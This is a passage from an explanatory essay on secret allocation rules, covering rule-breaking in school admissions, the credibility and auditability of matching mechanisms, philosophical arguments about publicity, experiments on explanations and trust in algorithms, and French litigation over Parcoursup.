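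Better checking can therefore lead people to replace a lie with a real change that is more wasteful. An office that sends inspectors to look for gas stoves will catch some families who falsely wrote "firewood", but it will also give others a reason to cook over a fire. Checking helps most when the real change would leave people worse off, even with the benefit, or when the office wants them to make it.

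In the Kenyan experiment, people changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the payment, although they seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. Those payments were only a few dollars a week, but a larger prize can make even a hidden formula worth reconstructing. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its secret formula and took $30,000 in a day. The effect of the prize's size is harder to judge by comparing the field studies, because a liver, a university place and a few dollars differ in much more than their value.

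A Colombian family that wanted to look poorer had to hide its possessions or go without them, but an official who could alter the record could lower the family's score without touching anything in the house. The family might use its knowledge of the formula once in several years, while the official could use it for hundreds of households and hope for votes from each. An agency therefore gains less by keeping its formula from the public if its own staff know the weights and can edit the answers, because applicants who know the right official can benefit from the formula without seeing it.

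## How secrecy lets a decision-maker break its own rule

A family that ranks schools honestly under deferred acceptance is trusting the district to run it. If the district does something else, by mistake or as a favour to someone, ranking honestly may put the family at a disadvantage. Most families see only their own child's result, so they may never find out.

### Departures that came to light

Washington, D.C., fills places at schools outside a child's neighbourhood by lottery, but the chancellor, who heads the school system, could also approve transfers at her own discretion. The blog post *School choice in District of Columbia* (2017) quotes The Washington Post's account of a confidential report by the city's inspector general, which the newspaper obtained in 2017. According to that account, Chancellor Kaya Henderson gave preferential treatment to seven of the ten people who asked her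 for special placements during the 2015 lottery. The parents she helped included two senior aides to Mayor Muriel Bowser.

Bowser conceded that there was "some fault in the process", the local broadcaster WTOP (2017) reported, and the city tightened its rules. In June 2017 the new chancellor, Antwan Wilson, told families that they could not use discretionary transfers to bypass the lottery. In July Bowser barred public officials from asking for such transfers. That autumn, Wilson's child moved to a sought-after high school outside the family's zone, where waiting lists in March had ranged from 57 to 347 students per grade.

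The official who arranged the move did not know the transfer policy but thought she had to act because the child was her boss's, according to her interview in the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Significant Activity Report* (2018). Asked whether the child had received preferential treatment, she answered, "Absolutely." The inspector general accepted that Wilson and the deputy mayor who helped him had apparently wanted to follow the rules, but both lost their posts, according to WTOP's *Probe details the events that led to ouster of 2 top DC school officials* (2018).

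Boston broke its own admissions rule by mistake. Its three selective "exam schools" admitted students by test scores and grades, but when the district moved to a new database in December 2018, it began converting some schools' grades wrongly. CommonWealth Beacon reported in 2020 that the error had affected 152 applicants over two years. Of these, 62 lost a place at any exam school and 90 lost their first choice, while 67 other students got in who should not have. A student's tutor alerted the district to the error.

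In 2023 Boston Public Schools wrongly told 26 sixth graders that they qualified to apply to its exam schools and 41 that they did not. Neither the district's data office nor an external auditor caught the error before the letters went out, according to WBUR's *Boston Public Schools admits it sent incorrect exam school eligibility letters* (2023).

In Gothenburg, Sweden, the youngest pupils are entitled to a school within about two kilometres of home, and the limit rises to eight for the oldest. The city is supposed to measure the distance along the route a child would walk or cycle. In 2020 a new computer system got the distances wrong, and nearly 450 pupils received incorrect places, according to Sirguiado and Xie. About 875 families appealed, according to the city's statement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020).

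An outside review then found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on the staff who handled individual cases. In a sample of placements, the reviewers found none that was wrong because of this pressure. However, Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that the office had no case management system and that the reviewers saw a risk that staff had changed decisions without good grounds. A family whose child was sent across the city could not have told whether the cause was a faulty calculation or a favour to somebody else.

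### Safe deviations

In *Credible Auctions* (2020), the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied which departures from an auction's rules bidders could detect. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest sealed bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer can claim that someone else bid $95 and charge the winner that amount. The winner can't disprove the claim, because a rival could have bid that much. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by inventing a rival bid.

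Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, applied the idea to matching, and Sirguiado and Xie extended it to school systems where students see only some of the results. They assume that students know the rule, the number of seats at each school and how each school ranks everyone, but not the lists other students submitted.

Let *f*(*P*) be the assignment that the announced rule produces from the submitted lists, and let *μ* be the assignment that the district actually makes. In Sirguiado and Xie's model, *μ* is a safe deviation if it meets three conditions:

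- *μ* is different from *f*(*P*).
- At least one student prefers *μ* to *f*(*P*).
- For each student, there are lists the others could have submitted that would have led *f* to produce everything this student sees of *μ*.

The lists described in the last condition give the student an innocent explanation. A rule is credible if it allows no safe deviation.

In the three-student market described earlier, students 1 and 2 want A, then B, then C, while student 3 wants B, then C, then A. School A ranks the students 3, 1, 2, and school B ranks them 1, 2, 3. The Boston mechanism gives 1-A, 2-C, 3-B. Suppose an official wants student 2 to have B and announces 1-A, 2-B, 3-C. Even if the district publishes all the results, each student can explain them:

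- Student 1 can suppose that everyone got their first choice, with student 2 listing B first and student 3 listing C first.
- Student 2, who lost A to student 1, can suppose that student 3 listed C first and left B free for the second round.
- Student 3 can suppose that student 2 also listed B first and won the seat on priority.

Student 3's explanation is false, because student 2 listed A first. But student 3 has no way of seeing that list.

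Under deferred acceptance, the correct result is 1-A, 2-B, 3-C, but an official wants student 3 to have B and announces 1-A, 2-C, 3-B. If each student sees only their own result, nobody notices the change. Student 1 gets A, as the rule requires. Student 2 can suppose that student 3 took A and student 1 took B, since each would have had the highest priority there. Student 3 can suppose that student 2 listed C first.

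If the district publishes all the results, student 2 can see that B admitted student 3, whom it ranks below student 2. Because student 2 listed B above C, deferred acceptance could not have produced this result, whatever the other students listed, so student 2 has proof that the district broke its rule.

### What public results can and cannot reveal

The same reasoning makes deferred acceptance credible in general when all results are public. If a school turns away a student and admits someone with lower priority, the rejected student can see it. The district can therefore hide a departure from the rule only if the new assignment is also stable. But deferred acceptance already gives every student the best school they could have in any stable assignment, so an official who switched to a different stable assignment would do no student a favour and would leave some worse off.

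A mistake could still go unnoticed. Suppose student 1 wants A, then B, student 3 wants B, then A, and student 2 wants only C. Deferred acceptance gives them all their first choices. If the district instead gives B to student 1 and A to student 3, each can suppose that the other had the same first choice as they did. Sirguiado and Xie don't count this as a safe deviation, because nobody gains, but Möller does. Under his definition, deferred acceptance rules out every safe deviation only if it works like a single queue, in which students choose one after another in a fixed order.

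Möller's stricter test matters because a district may break its rule without meaning to favour any student. In 1995 critics accused the National Resident Matching Program, which places American medical graduates, of breaking a promise to use a procedure that applicants could not manipulate. Möller notes that an independent study later confirmed the accusation.

Sirguiado and Xie also compare rules that both allow safe deviations. They call rule A more credible than rule B if B allows a safe deviation in every market where A does. The table shows which rule is more credible in their comparisons.

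| What students see | Deferred acceptance or Boston | Deferred acceptance or top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's results | Deferred acceptance | Deferred acceptance |
| Some of the results | Deferred acceptance | No general ranking |
| Only their own result | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |

Top trading cycles lets students trade places at schools where they have priority, so a student who sees someone with lower priority admitted to a better school can attribute this to a trade. This lets an official hide favours even when all results are public. In one of Sirguiado and Xie's examples, the district secretly cancels a trade between two students and gives one of the seats to a third.

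The ranking reverses when students see only their own results. In the earlier variant of the market, where student 3 prefers B, then A, then C, deferred acceptance gives 1-B, 2-C, 3-A, although students 1 and 3 would both like to swap. If the district secretly lets them, no student can tell from their own result. Top trading cycles makes this swap openly. The district could secretly undo it, but that would help nobody. Any other deviation in this market would be detected, because B ranks student 1 first and A ranks student 3 first, so neither student would accept a school they like less than that one as a correct result.

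The swap that counts against deferred acceptance here is fairly harmless. Two students gain and student 2 gets C either way, although student 2 has a better claim to B than student 3. Sirguiado and Xie use an example of the same kind to prove that top trading cycles ranks strictly above deferred acceptance. Their ranking alone does not show that top trading cycles protects better against favours at another student's expense.

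Sirguiado and Xie think most real systems are closer to showing each student only their own results than to showing them everyone's. The guarantee for deferred acceptance is also fragile, since hiding some results from just one student can make a safe deviation possible.

### When lottery numbers stay hidden

To check that the rule was followed, families need to see the priorities behind the results as well as every result. Where a lottery breaks ties, a family may know its own child's lottery number but nobody else's.

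Suppose school B has no fixed priorities and its lottery ranks the students 1, 2, 3. Student 2 knows only that they came second. If the district gives B to student 3, student 2 can suppose that student 3 came first. The district can therefore deviate from deferred acceptance without being detected, even though all the results are public. Sirguiado and Xie find that deferred acceptance is then no longer more credible than top trading cycles, though it is still more credible than the Boston mechanism.

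If every student has equal priority everywhere and schools may hold separate lotteries, top trading cycles is more credible than deferred acceptance, no matter how many results students see. If all schools share one lottery and there is no other priority, the two rules are equally credible, because both let students choose in the order of their lottery numbers. Sirguiado and Xie advise districts that use deferred acceptance to disclose enough about the draw for students to verify their places.

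### Checking a result against a cutoff

A family can check for a broken priority without seeing every other child's result. Möller considers students who know only their own scores and results, plus the cutoff the district publicly claims for each school. He finds that whenever the district departs from deferred acceptance and produces an unstable assignment, at least one of these students can detect the departure.

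Suppose students 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 90, 80 and 70 at school B, and the district again gives B to student 3 and sends student 2 to C. No single published cutoff can satisfy both students. If the district publishes the true cutoff of 70, student 2 can see that a score of 80 should have been enough. If it publishes a false cutoff of 85, student 2 will accept the refusal, but student 3 will know that B admitted someone with 70.

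However, student 3, the only person who could expose the false cutoff, got a better school because of it. Möller's result guarantees that someone could detect the departure, but not that they would report it. His model leaves out officials who bribe participants to keep quiet.

In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* (2026), the economists Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan ask how a district can reassure students without revealing other people's lists or priorities. A student may doubt that the district worked out the result correctly, or that it used the promised procedure. Published cutoffs can settle the first doubt, and so can what they call predictable procedures, in which students make choices over several stages and learn from feedback along the way.

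Hakimov explains in a summary of the work that a district needs both cutoffs and a predictable procedure to rule out a corrupt official switching procedures or giving students false information. Möller's analysis makes clear that, with cutoffs alone, a district could switch to another stable rule and publish its genuine cutoffs without any student seeing anything wrong.

Chinese cities have changed their admissions rules to make results easier to check. Most reserve at least half the places at their best high schools for graduates of particular middle schools and award the rest in open competition. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions*, found that 23 of 35 major cities filled the reserved and open places in separate stages. Students can compare their scores with the published cutoffs for each stage to see whether they got the best school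 they qualified for.

The other 12 cities filled all the places at once. Under the most common version, a school might admit two students to open places and a student with a score between theirs to a reserved place. Students often thought this was a mistake. Shenzhen used this version until it switched to two stages in 2022.

However, the two-stage rules make it risky to list schools honestly. A student may have to choose between a safe place in the first stage and the chance of a better one in the second. Hu and Zhang propose forms of deferred acceptance that are strategy-proof and still let students check their results, so a city does not have to choose between the two. But they assume that the published cutoffs are true.

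### How many people must compare notes

If the district publishes nothing, applicants can still compare what they know. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) measure how easy this is by the number of applicants who must pool their lists, priorities and results to prove any possible departure from the district's rule.

For the Boston mechanism, information from two students is always enough to show that the official broke the rule. When the official secretly gave B to student 2, student 3 had listed B first and student 2 had listed it second, which proves that student 2 should not have B.

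Under deferred acceptance, proving some departures from the rule requires information from every applicant. Suppose student 1 wanted A but was mistakenly assigned to B, and student 3 wanted B but was mistakenly assigned to A. Comparing their results would show that both wanted to swap, but this wouldn't prove a mistake, because deferred acceptance sometimes produces such results. It would have done so here if student 2 had applied to A and then B. Student 2 would have displaced student 3 at B, student 3 would have displaced student 1 at A, and student 1 would then have displaced student 2 at B. Only student 2's list, which ranks C first, shows that this did not happen.

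This difficult case is another departure that helps nobody. Departures that favour someone are easier to prove. If every seat is full and a departure from deferred acceptance makes someone better off, some student must have been denied a place at a school that admitted someone with lower priority. Those two students could prove the departure by comparing priorities, although the one with the seat may not want to help.

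The number of records needed to prove a departure from a rule also affects what an auditor can learn from incomplete records. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2024), Grigoryan and Möller consider an auditor who sees a random share *p* of the records in a large system. The auditor has about a *p*² chance of seeing both records in a particular pair, or 81% if *p* is 90%. That pair can be enough to prove a departure from the Boston mechanism. The same auditor would have no chance of proving some departures from deferred acceptance.

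Audits can still uncover a great deal. Grigoryan and Möller quote the findings of one in Chicago, where the school board's inspector general checked more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17 and nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals had favoured the children of school employees, and one had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. Many other principals did not know all the rules, which the district kept in several places, and some failures may have been paperwork errors.

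### Wrong scores and private records

Comparing a score with a cutoff is useful only if the score is right. In Boston, a family would have concluded that the refusal was fair if it had compared its child's wrongly converted grades with a correct cutoff. The tutor found the error by comparing the student's grades with the official admissions score. A district can make such errors easier to find by sending each family the data it used, such as the converted grades or the measured walking distance.

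Families can't easily check the data on other people's children, so the district has to look for false addresses and similar claims itself. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under deferred acceptance, the district can get the same result as checking every claim by checking only those that could lift a student over a cutoff. In simulations, this took about one check per student, 76% fewer than checking every claim.

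Checking only the students who appear to have won places is not enough. A student might use a false claim to displace someone from one school, then lose the seat in a later round. By then the displaced student may have applied elsewhere and pushed out somebody else.

Publishing results also lets other families learn where each child goes to school, and published priorities might reveal a child's disability, low family income or approximate address. Chinese officials customarily name the students who receive reserved places, in part to show that there was no corruption. Grigoryan and Möller point out that when two people's records are enough to prove that a decision-maker broke a rule, everyone else's can stay private. This is an argument for the Boston mechanism, but a weak one if families must lie about their preferences to get a good school.

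Publishing cutoffs is a better trade-off for a district that uses deferred acceptance. Cutoffs reveal one unnamed student's score or lottery number at each school, and they let every rejected family check whether a favour to someone else deprived it of a place. An auditor could guard against false cutoffs by checking them against the records of admitted students, without seeing anyone's preferences. Cryptographic commitments may reduce the need to trust the auditor.

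Published cutoffs would not have exposed the favours in Washington, because the chancellors arranged them outside the lottery. Families on the waiting list for the high school would have needed to know that a student had skipped the list and enrolled after the school year began. The inspector general learned of that transfer from a confidential complaint.

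## Whether secret rules lose public acceptance

Families may accept a result they cannot check, even when it is wrong. When a grading error in Boston kept children out of the city's exam schools, their families at first had no particular reason to object. The district's decisions stood, although it had no right to reject those children.

A decision-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, and in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right and go along with the result. Philosophers mostly argue about the right, while political scientists and psychologists measure the belief. Philosophical arguments about whether an office is entitled to hide its formula cannot show that the public will mind, and surveys of the public cannot settle whether the office is entitled to hide it.

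### Arguments for public rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) examines a test for political principles that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. Under this test, actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle on which someone acts. One of Kant's examples is a large state that means to absorb a small neighbour. If it announced this plan, small states would unite against it, so the plan can succeed only in secret. Kant takes this as a sign that the plan is unjust. Passing the test does not make a principle right, since a ruler with enough power can announce an unjust plan and still carry it out.

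Whether a hidden formula fails Kant's test depends on how the principle behind it is worded. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave, yet the raid is not unjust, and the police can say publicly that they raid criminal gangs without warning. Similarly, a welfare office that publishes how much weight it gives to owning a gas stove may get false answers about stoves, but it can safely announce that it scores households and hides the weights to prevent lying. Kant did not say how general the wording should be, so an office could make almost any secret pass by wording its principle broadly enough.

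The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat the principle. Such a defeat counts against the principle only if the people who would cause it have morally good grounds. A family that lies about its stove has no such grounds, so the office may keep the weights secret. Suppose instead that the formula counts a disability against applicants, and the office hides this because they would protest. Their protest would be justified, so the need for secrecy would be a sign of injustice. In practice, outsiders can't tell which kind of secret it is without seeing the formula.

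John Rawls wanted principles of justice to serve as a public standard, and he held that their success must not depend on people's ignorance of them. People must be able to work out what the principles require and verify that others are complying. Rawls had in mind the principles that govern a society's main institutions, so applying his conditions to the weights in a benefits formula is a further step. Verification can also apply to a group as a whole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can tell whether people generally refrain from littering without knowing whether each person does. Published error rates might likewise show whether an office generally pays the poor.

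Rawls's defenders argue that people can freely endorse the rules they live under only if they know them, and that citizens who can see each other complying share in a joint achievement. They also argue that people are more likely to support institutions when they can see that those institutions are just. This last argument depends on a psychological claim that experiments can test.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice may require only an honest effort. Britons in the Second World War expected everyone to "do his bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was or check who had done it. One reply is that vague and unverifiable demands are tolerable when they burden people little compared with the good they do. As the burden grows, people have a stronger claim to know what the rule requires and whether others are following it. On this reasoning, a family that loses its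 main income under a formula has a strong claim to see that formula.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further and claimed that a system of secret rules is not law at all. He imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, and he thought nobody could be morally obliged to obey a rule kept secret from them. Pomona College's course notes, *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), reconstruct his argument as follows: Rex has laws only if his subjects are morally obliged to obey them, and they are not, so he has none. The notes reject the first premise, because a state can have immoral laws that nobody ought to obey. They add that someone directing evil henchmen would also need to avoid Rex's failures when giving orders, which makes it doubtful that avoiding them is a kind of morality.

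Even if Fuller is right, his argument is about rules that people must obey. The household must answer truthfully, and the office tells it so. The weights are instructions for officials on what to do with the answers, and they don't require a household to do anything, such as cook with firewood.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin offer an argument that does cover such weights, because it starts from the effect of a decision on people's lives. They were writing about health services that cannot afford every treatment. Since people disagree deeply about who should go without, Daniels and Sabin look for a process that all sides could accept as fair. As Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, summarise it, the process must meet four conditions:

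- The decision-maker is fully open about the grounds for its decisions.
- Those affected can agree that its reasons are relevant.
- It can revise a decision in the light of new evidence and arguments.
- Someone enforces the other three conditions.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital and states the first condition more bluntly: "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". Publishing reasons also lets people compare cases. *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* describes the idea that an institution will gradually convince people of its moral commitments if it treats similar cases alike and justifies any differences.

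The framework requires a health service to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. It may not require the service to publish every weight in a scoring formula, if the service explains what the formula counts and why. In *Justice and procedure*, the bioethicist Rid raises a more serious objection by asking how the process is supposed to produce fair limits on care. A committee could publish its reasons, hear appeals and still settle on an unfair rule.

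### Arguments for keeping some rules from the public

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that some conduct is right only if few people know it is right. He compared lying with celibacy, since both would be disastrous if everyone practised them. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. If it openly permitted useful lies, people would feel less aversion to lying and would tell more of them. A utilitarian, who judges conduct by its effect on general happiness, might therefore keep the permission secret, along with the opinion that such secrecy is justified. The Amsterdam school boards faced a similar problem with padded lists, which did less harm when fewer families knew about them.

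In *Publicity in morality* (2010), the philosopher Brad Hooker defends the opposite view, that moral rules must be suitable for being "widely known and explicitly recognized". People use such rules to teach their children and to justify their behaviour to others, and they can't do either with a rule that must stay hidden. If a family had lost a place to someone with a padded list, the Amsterdam boards could hardly have justified their silence about padding by telling the family it was for their own good.

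The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen accepted that the public should know what the law forbids, but questioned whether it must also know the rules judges use to decide cases. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers can tell the public not to steal, and give officials different instructions about whom to punish. He calls this "acoustic separation".

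His main example is duress. If people know that courts excuse crimes committed under threat, some may give in to threats they could have resisted. But if courts refuse the excuse, they punish people for yielding to pressure that the judge might have yielded to as well. If the public can't hear what judges are told, lawmakers can avoid the choice by announcing only the prohibition to the public and telling judges to be merciful. Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems sometimes work a little like this, because some messages reach lawyers more reliably than they reach anyone else. He presents this as a way of understanding the law and says he is not endorsing it.

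Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replies that the rules courts actually apply don't stay secret. Courts publish their opinions, and jurors can talk about a case after the trial. Repeat offenders learn the rules each time the state prosecutes them, and pass them on in prison. The people who remain unaware are mostly those who were going to obey anyway. Singer also expects the public to lose respect for the law, because people who know only its harsh public version will think it out of touch with their own sense of right and wrong.

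Dan-Cohen had suggested that courts could deny the excuse of duress to anyone who relied on knowing about it. Singer responds with the example of a criminal law professor who is threatened with death unless she raises a grade. Nobody could prove whether she relied on her knowledge of the excuse, so a court would probably have to deny it to her because she knew about it, even though she acted out of the same fear as anyone else. Colombia's local officials, who had the poverty formula, seem to have been the kind of insiders Singer worried about.

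Dan-Cohen's example is an unusually easy case for secrecy because the hidden rule is lenient. He observes that people are unlikely to complain when they expected punishment and did not get it. A family that expected help has good reason to complain if it is denied benefits under a hidden formula.

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, deals with this harsher kind of scarcity. Most of its examples come from medical technology, according to Kirkus Reviews. The economist Gordon Tullock also reviewed the book, and the blog post *Gordon Tullock on avoiding difficult decisions about saving lives* lists dialysis machines, wartime military service and permission to have children among the things being rationed. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that a society which holds life to be priceless has trouble admitting that it lets people die to save money. It may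 therefore leave the choice to a body that gives no reasons, such as a jury, or treat the shortage as bad luck. This protects a belief that people value, but it is somewhat dishonest.

The obvious reply is that the people spared distress are not the ones who go without. Hiding a shortage also makes it harder to argue for ending it. In the early 1960s an anonymous committee of citizens in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get dialysis. Many readers were appalled when a magazine article revealed that the committee considered factors such as marital status, income and occupation. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost every American who needed it. The publicity was only one of several causes, but voters could not have objected to the committee's choices without knowing about them.

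### Explaining a decision or opening up the process

Most experiments on disclosure and acceptance give people a short account of a decision, randomly vary what else they learn, and ask how fair or trustworthy they find it. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues used this design in *When does transparency generate legitimacy* to study decisions that representatives make in schools. Openness increased acceptance of the procedure, but representatives who met behind closed doors could also improve their standing considerably by carefully explaining the decision afterwards. An earlier version of the work (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) reported that opening the meeting worked better than such an explanation only if people saw something close to an ideal debate, with respectful and rational argument.

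In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, the political scientist Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested separately how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its result affect trust. Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access did, although the effects differed between the two cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. FORRT's catalogue of replications records a mixed outcome in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations increased trust again, but this time access mattered too.

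Access alone has a weak effect in such studies, which is unsurprising because few participants could do much with an algorithm in the time they have. Outside the laboratory, campaigners can spend months studying the code and tell the public what they found, as La Quadrature du Net did with the French benefits score. An experiment that shows isolated individuals a link to an algorithm cannot measure how such reports affect trust, and they could raise or lower it.

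*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of explanation for a police algorithm's recommendations. Any explanation increased trust, in what people did as well as what they said. An earlier abstract of the research, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the increase as major and the differences between kinds of explanation as limited. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that also told people what they could do to get the outcome they wanted. According to the abstract, adding this advice had a "limited but real" effect.

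These results are encouraging for a decision-maker that fears gaming, because instructions for getting a better outcome, which a would-be cheat most wants, added relatively little to trust. An office might gain most of the available trust by explaining what it considered and why, without giving the weights. But people receiving advice from the police have less at stake than people losing a benefit. Participants in a study of automated lending said they wanted explanations to cover, among other things, how each feature affected the result and what an applicant could do about it.

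Not every study finds a benefit from explanations. In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues found no apparent effect of explainability on trust in a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries that used low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios.

### When more detail lowers trust

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the best-known evidence that people can be told too much. Its 103 participants were taking an online course in which students marked each other's work and software combined the marks into a grade. One group saw only the grade. A second also read an explanation of how the software corrected for biased and inaccurate markers. A third got the grade, the explanation, the raw marks and the software's adjustments to them.

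Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. That benefit disappeared when they also saw the raw marks. A disappointed student with the raw marks can see where the markers disagreed, and may decide that the harshest one was wrong. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few students, and even fewer who were disappointed.

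Showing people how officials reach decisions can also disappoint them. In a 2010 experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen found that people who read more about a local council's deliberations thought the council less competent than people who read less. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014), in *The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization*, found that the effect of openness depended on what people already knew about the issue and how much they trusted government in general. An average effect can therefore hide gains in trust among some participants and losses among others.

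The effect of openness may also depend on what is being decided. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht 2014) starts from earlier findings that openness can reduce acceptance. De Fine Licht proposed that openness would help less where officials trade lives or well-being against money than in less sensitive areas such as leisure, and her experiment broadly supported this. Calabresi and Bobbitt would have predicted the same. This does not mean that health services should hide their reasons, since people may be reacting to something they have every right to dislike.

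### The effect of losing

People judge a procedure partly by what they got from it. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues tested this in many experiments, some with imaginary decisions and some in the field. Whether people liked the outcome had by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted the decision. Fair procedures also helped, but governments could gain little acceptance by changing procedures.

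A school district cannot give every family its first choice, and it needs the disappointed families to accept the result. In Kizilcec's study, disclosure made a difference only to people who were disappointed with their result. So even if disclosure has a small average effect, it may matter to the people most likely to appeal, protest or move away. But Esaiasson and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure is unlikely to make a refusal welcome.

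The experiments are weaker evidence about secrecy than about explanation. Participants who receive no explanation usually don't learn that one was refused. A real claimant may ask for the formula, be turned down and then read in a newspaper that the agency had hidden an error. Short scenarios don't reproduce this, and usually record only one reaction to one decision. A published rule can also lose trust through a scandal, as Germany's transplant score may have done.

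### Whether the trust is deserved

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust an algorithm more because they see the government trying to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a poor explanation of a bad rule could raise trust as much as a good explanation of a sound one. Consumer psychologists have found a similar effect in people who read no explanation. Believing that they could look one up made people feel that they understood an algorithm, and led some to rely on it without good reason.

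In three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022), people demanded less transparency from humans than from algorithms, even though judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reached a decision. An agency that replaced its formula with an inspector's hunches might therefore face fewer complaints, even if the hunches were less accurate and more biased.

A better experiment would vary the quality of the rule as well as the amount of disclosure. If disclosure helps people judge the rule, it should increase trust in a good one and reduce trust in a bad one. De Fine Licht and colleagues came close to this design by varying how well representatives argued. They found that an open meeting worked better than a later explanation only when the argument was good. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues found that people with better statistical knowledge trusted algorithms less when the stakes were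 high. This may be a sensible reaction, but an agency that measured success by trust alone would count it as a failure.

According to *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), an article on national security, public reasons can also improve decisions and deter abuses of authority. An official who expects a challenge has a motive to check the file before deciding. But the explanation has to be specific enough to challenge. A refused family may feel that someone has taken the trouble to explain when the welfare office cites its "living conditions", but it needs to know that the office's record shows a gas stove before it can point out that it doesn't have one.

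## Court and political disputes over secret allocation rules

When an office refuses to explain a decision, or explains it too vaguely for anyone to challenge, people can ask a court to make it reveal the rule it used. Campaigners have done this in France, Spain and the Netherlands, and began a similar case in the United States in 2026. The European governments gave different reasons for secrecy.

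| System | What it decides | What the authority withheld | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcoursup, France | University places | Each course's detailed criteria | Secrecy of deliberations |
| BOSCO, Spain | Discounts on electricity bills | Source code | Intellectual property, computer security |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Whom to investigate for fraud | Risk model and indicators | Gaming |
| Family benefits score, France | Which households to check | Variables and weights | Gaming |

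An authority that fears gaming is worried about what applicants will do once they know the criteria. Intellectual property and trade secrecy claims are about competitors copying a program, security claims are about attackers breaking into the computers that run it, and privacy claims are about other people's records. A good argument on one ground may be irrelevant to another. For example, knowing how much a gas stove counts in an assessment of poverty does not help a family break into a database.

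### University places in France

Until 2017, French school-leavers applied to university through a national platform called APB, on which they ranked their choices. Some oversubscribed courses were not allowed to select applicants by academic record. For these courses, the law required the ministry to consider where applicants lived, their family circumstances and the preferences they had expressed, but set no method for combining the three. In 2016 the ministry sent the source code, on paper, to Droits des lycéens, an association of school pupils, after the commission that advises on access to public documents supported the association's request.

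Because APB took stated preferences into account, families had some reason to list an oversubscribed course higher than they otherwise would, as under the Boston mechanism. They could have worked this out from the law without seeing the code. APB ran for only one more admissions round, so there was little opportunity to find out whether seeing the code changed their lists.

The political argument was mostly about the lottery that APB used to choose between otherwise equal applicants. Nearly 170 courses had relied on it, according to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In 2018 the government replaced APB with Parcoursup, which does not use a lottery.

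The ministry publishes the code of Parcoursup's central algorithm, which calculates each day's offers, as it explained in another answer published by the Assemblée nationale. But that algorithm needs a ranking of the applicants to each course. A university committee reviews the applications, sometimes using its own software, and the 2018 law exempted these local methods from normal disclosure duties. Applicants could ask about the criteria used for their own application only after the university had decided on it, and outsiders had no right to the information.

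The students' union UNEF challenged the exemption, whose official purpose was to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, not to prevent gaming. In AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020), the union's lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, called this justification a decoy. He argued that defining an algorithm is not part of deliberating about candidates, so a university could publish its algorithm without revealing any deliberations.

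In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, the Constitutional Council largely sided with the government. It accepted parliament's view that a committee's choice of criteria could not be separated from its assessment of the applicants. It also noted that software could not make the decision alone, that applicants could read each course's general expectations before applying, and that rejected applicants could ask for reasons. But it considered it disproportionate to keep the criteria from everyone else after admissions had closed. Each institution must therefore publish the criteria it used and report how far it relied on algorithms.

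The judges did not mention gaming, but a university that feared it might have chosen much the same arrangement, with general expectations disclosed beforehand and details afterwards. The details would not stay hidden for long, because applicants can learn from the previous year's report what a course is likely to value. Universities now publish more than 11,000 reports a year, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, and since February 2021 a decree has required them to publish the reports on Parcoursup itself.

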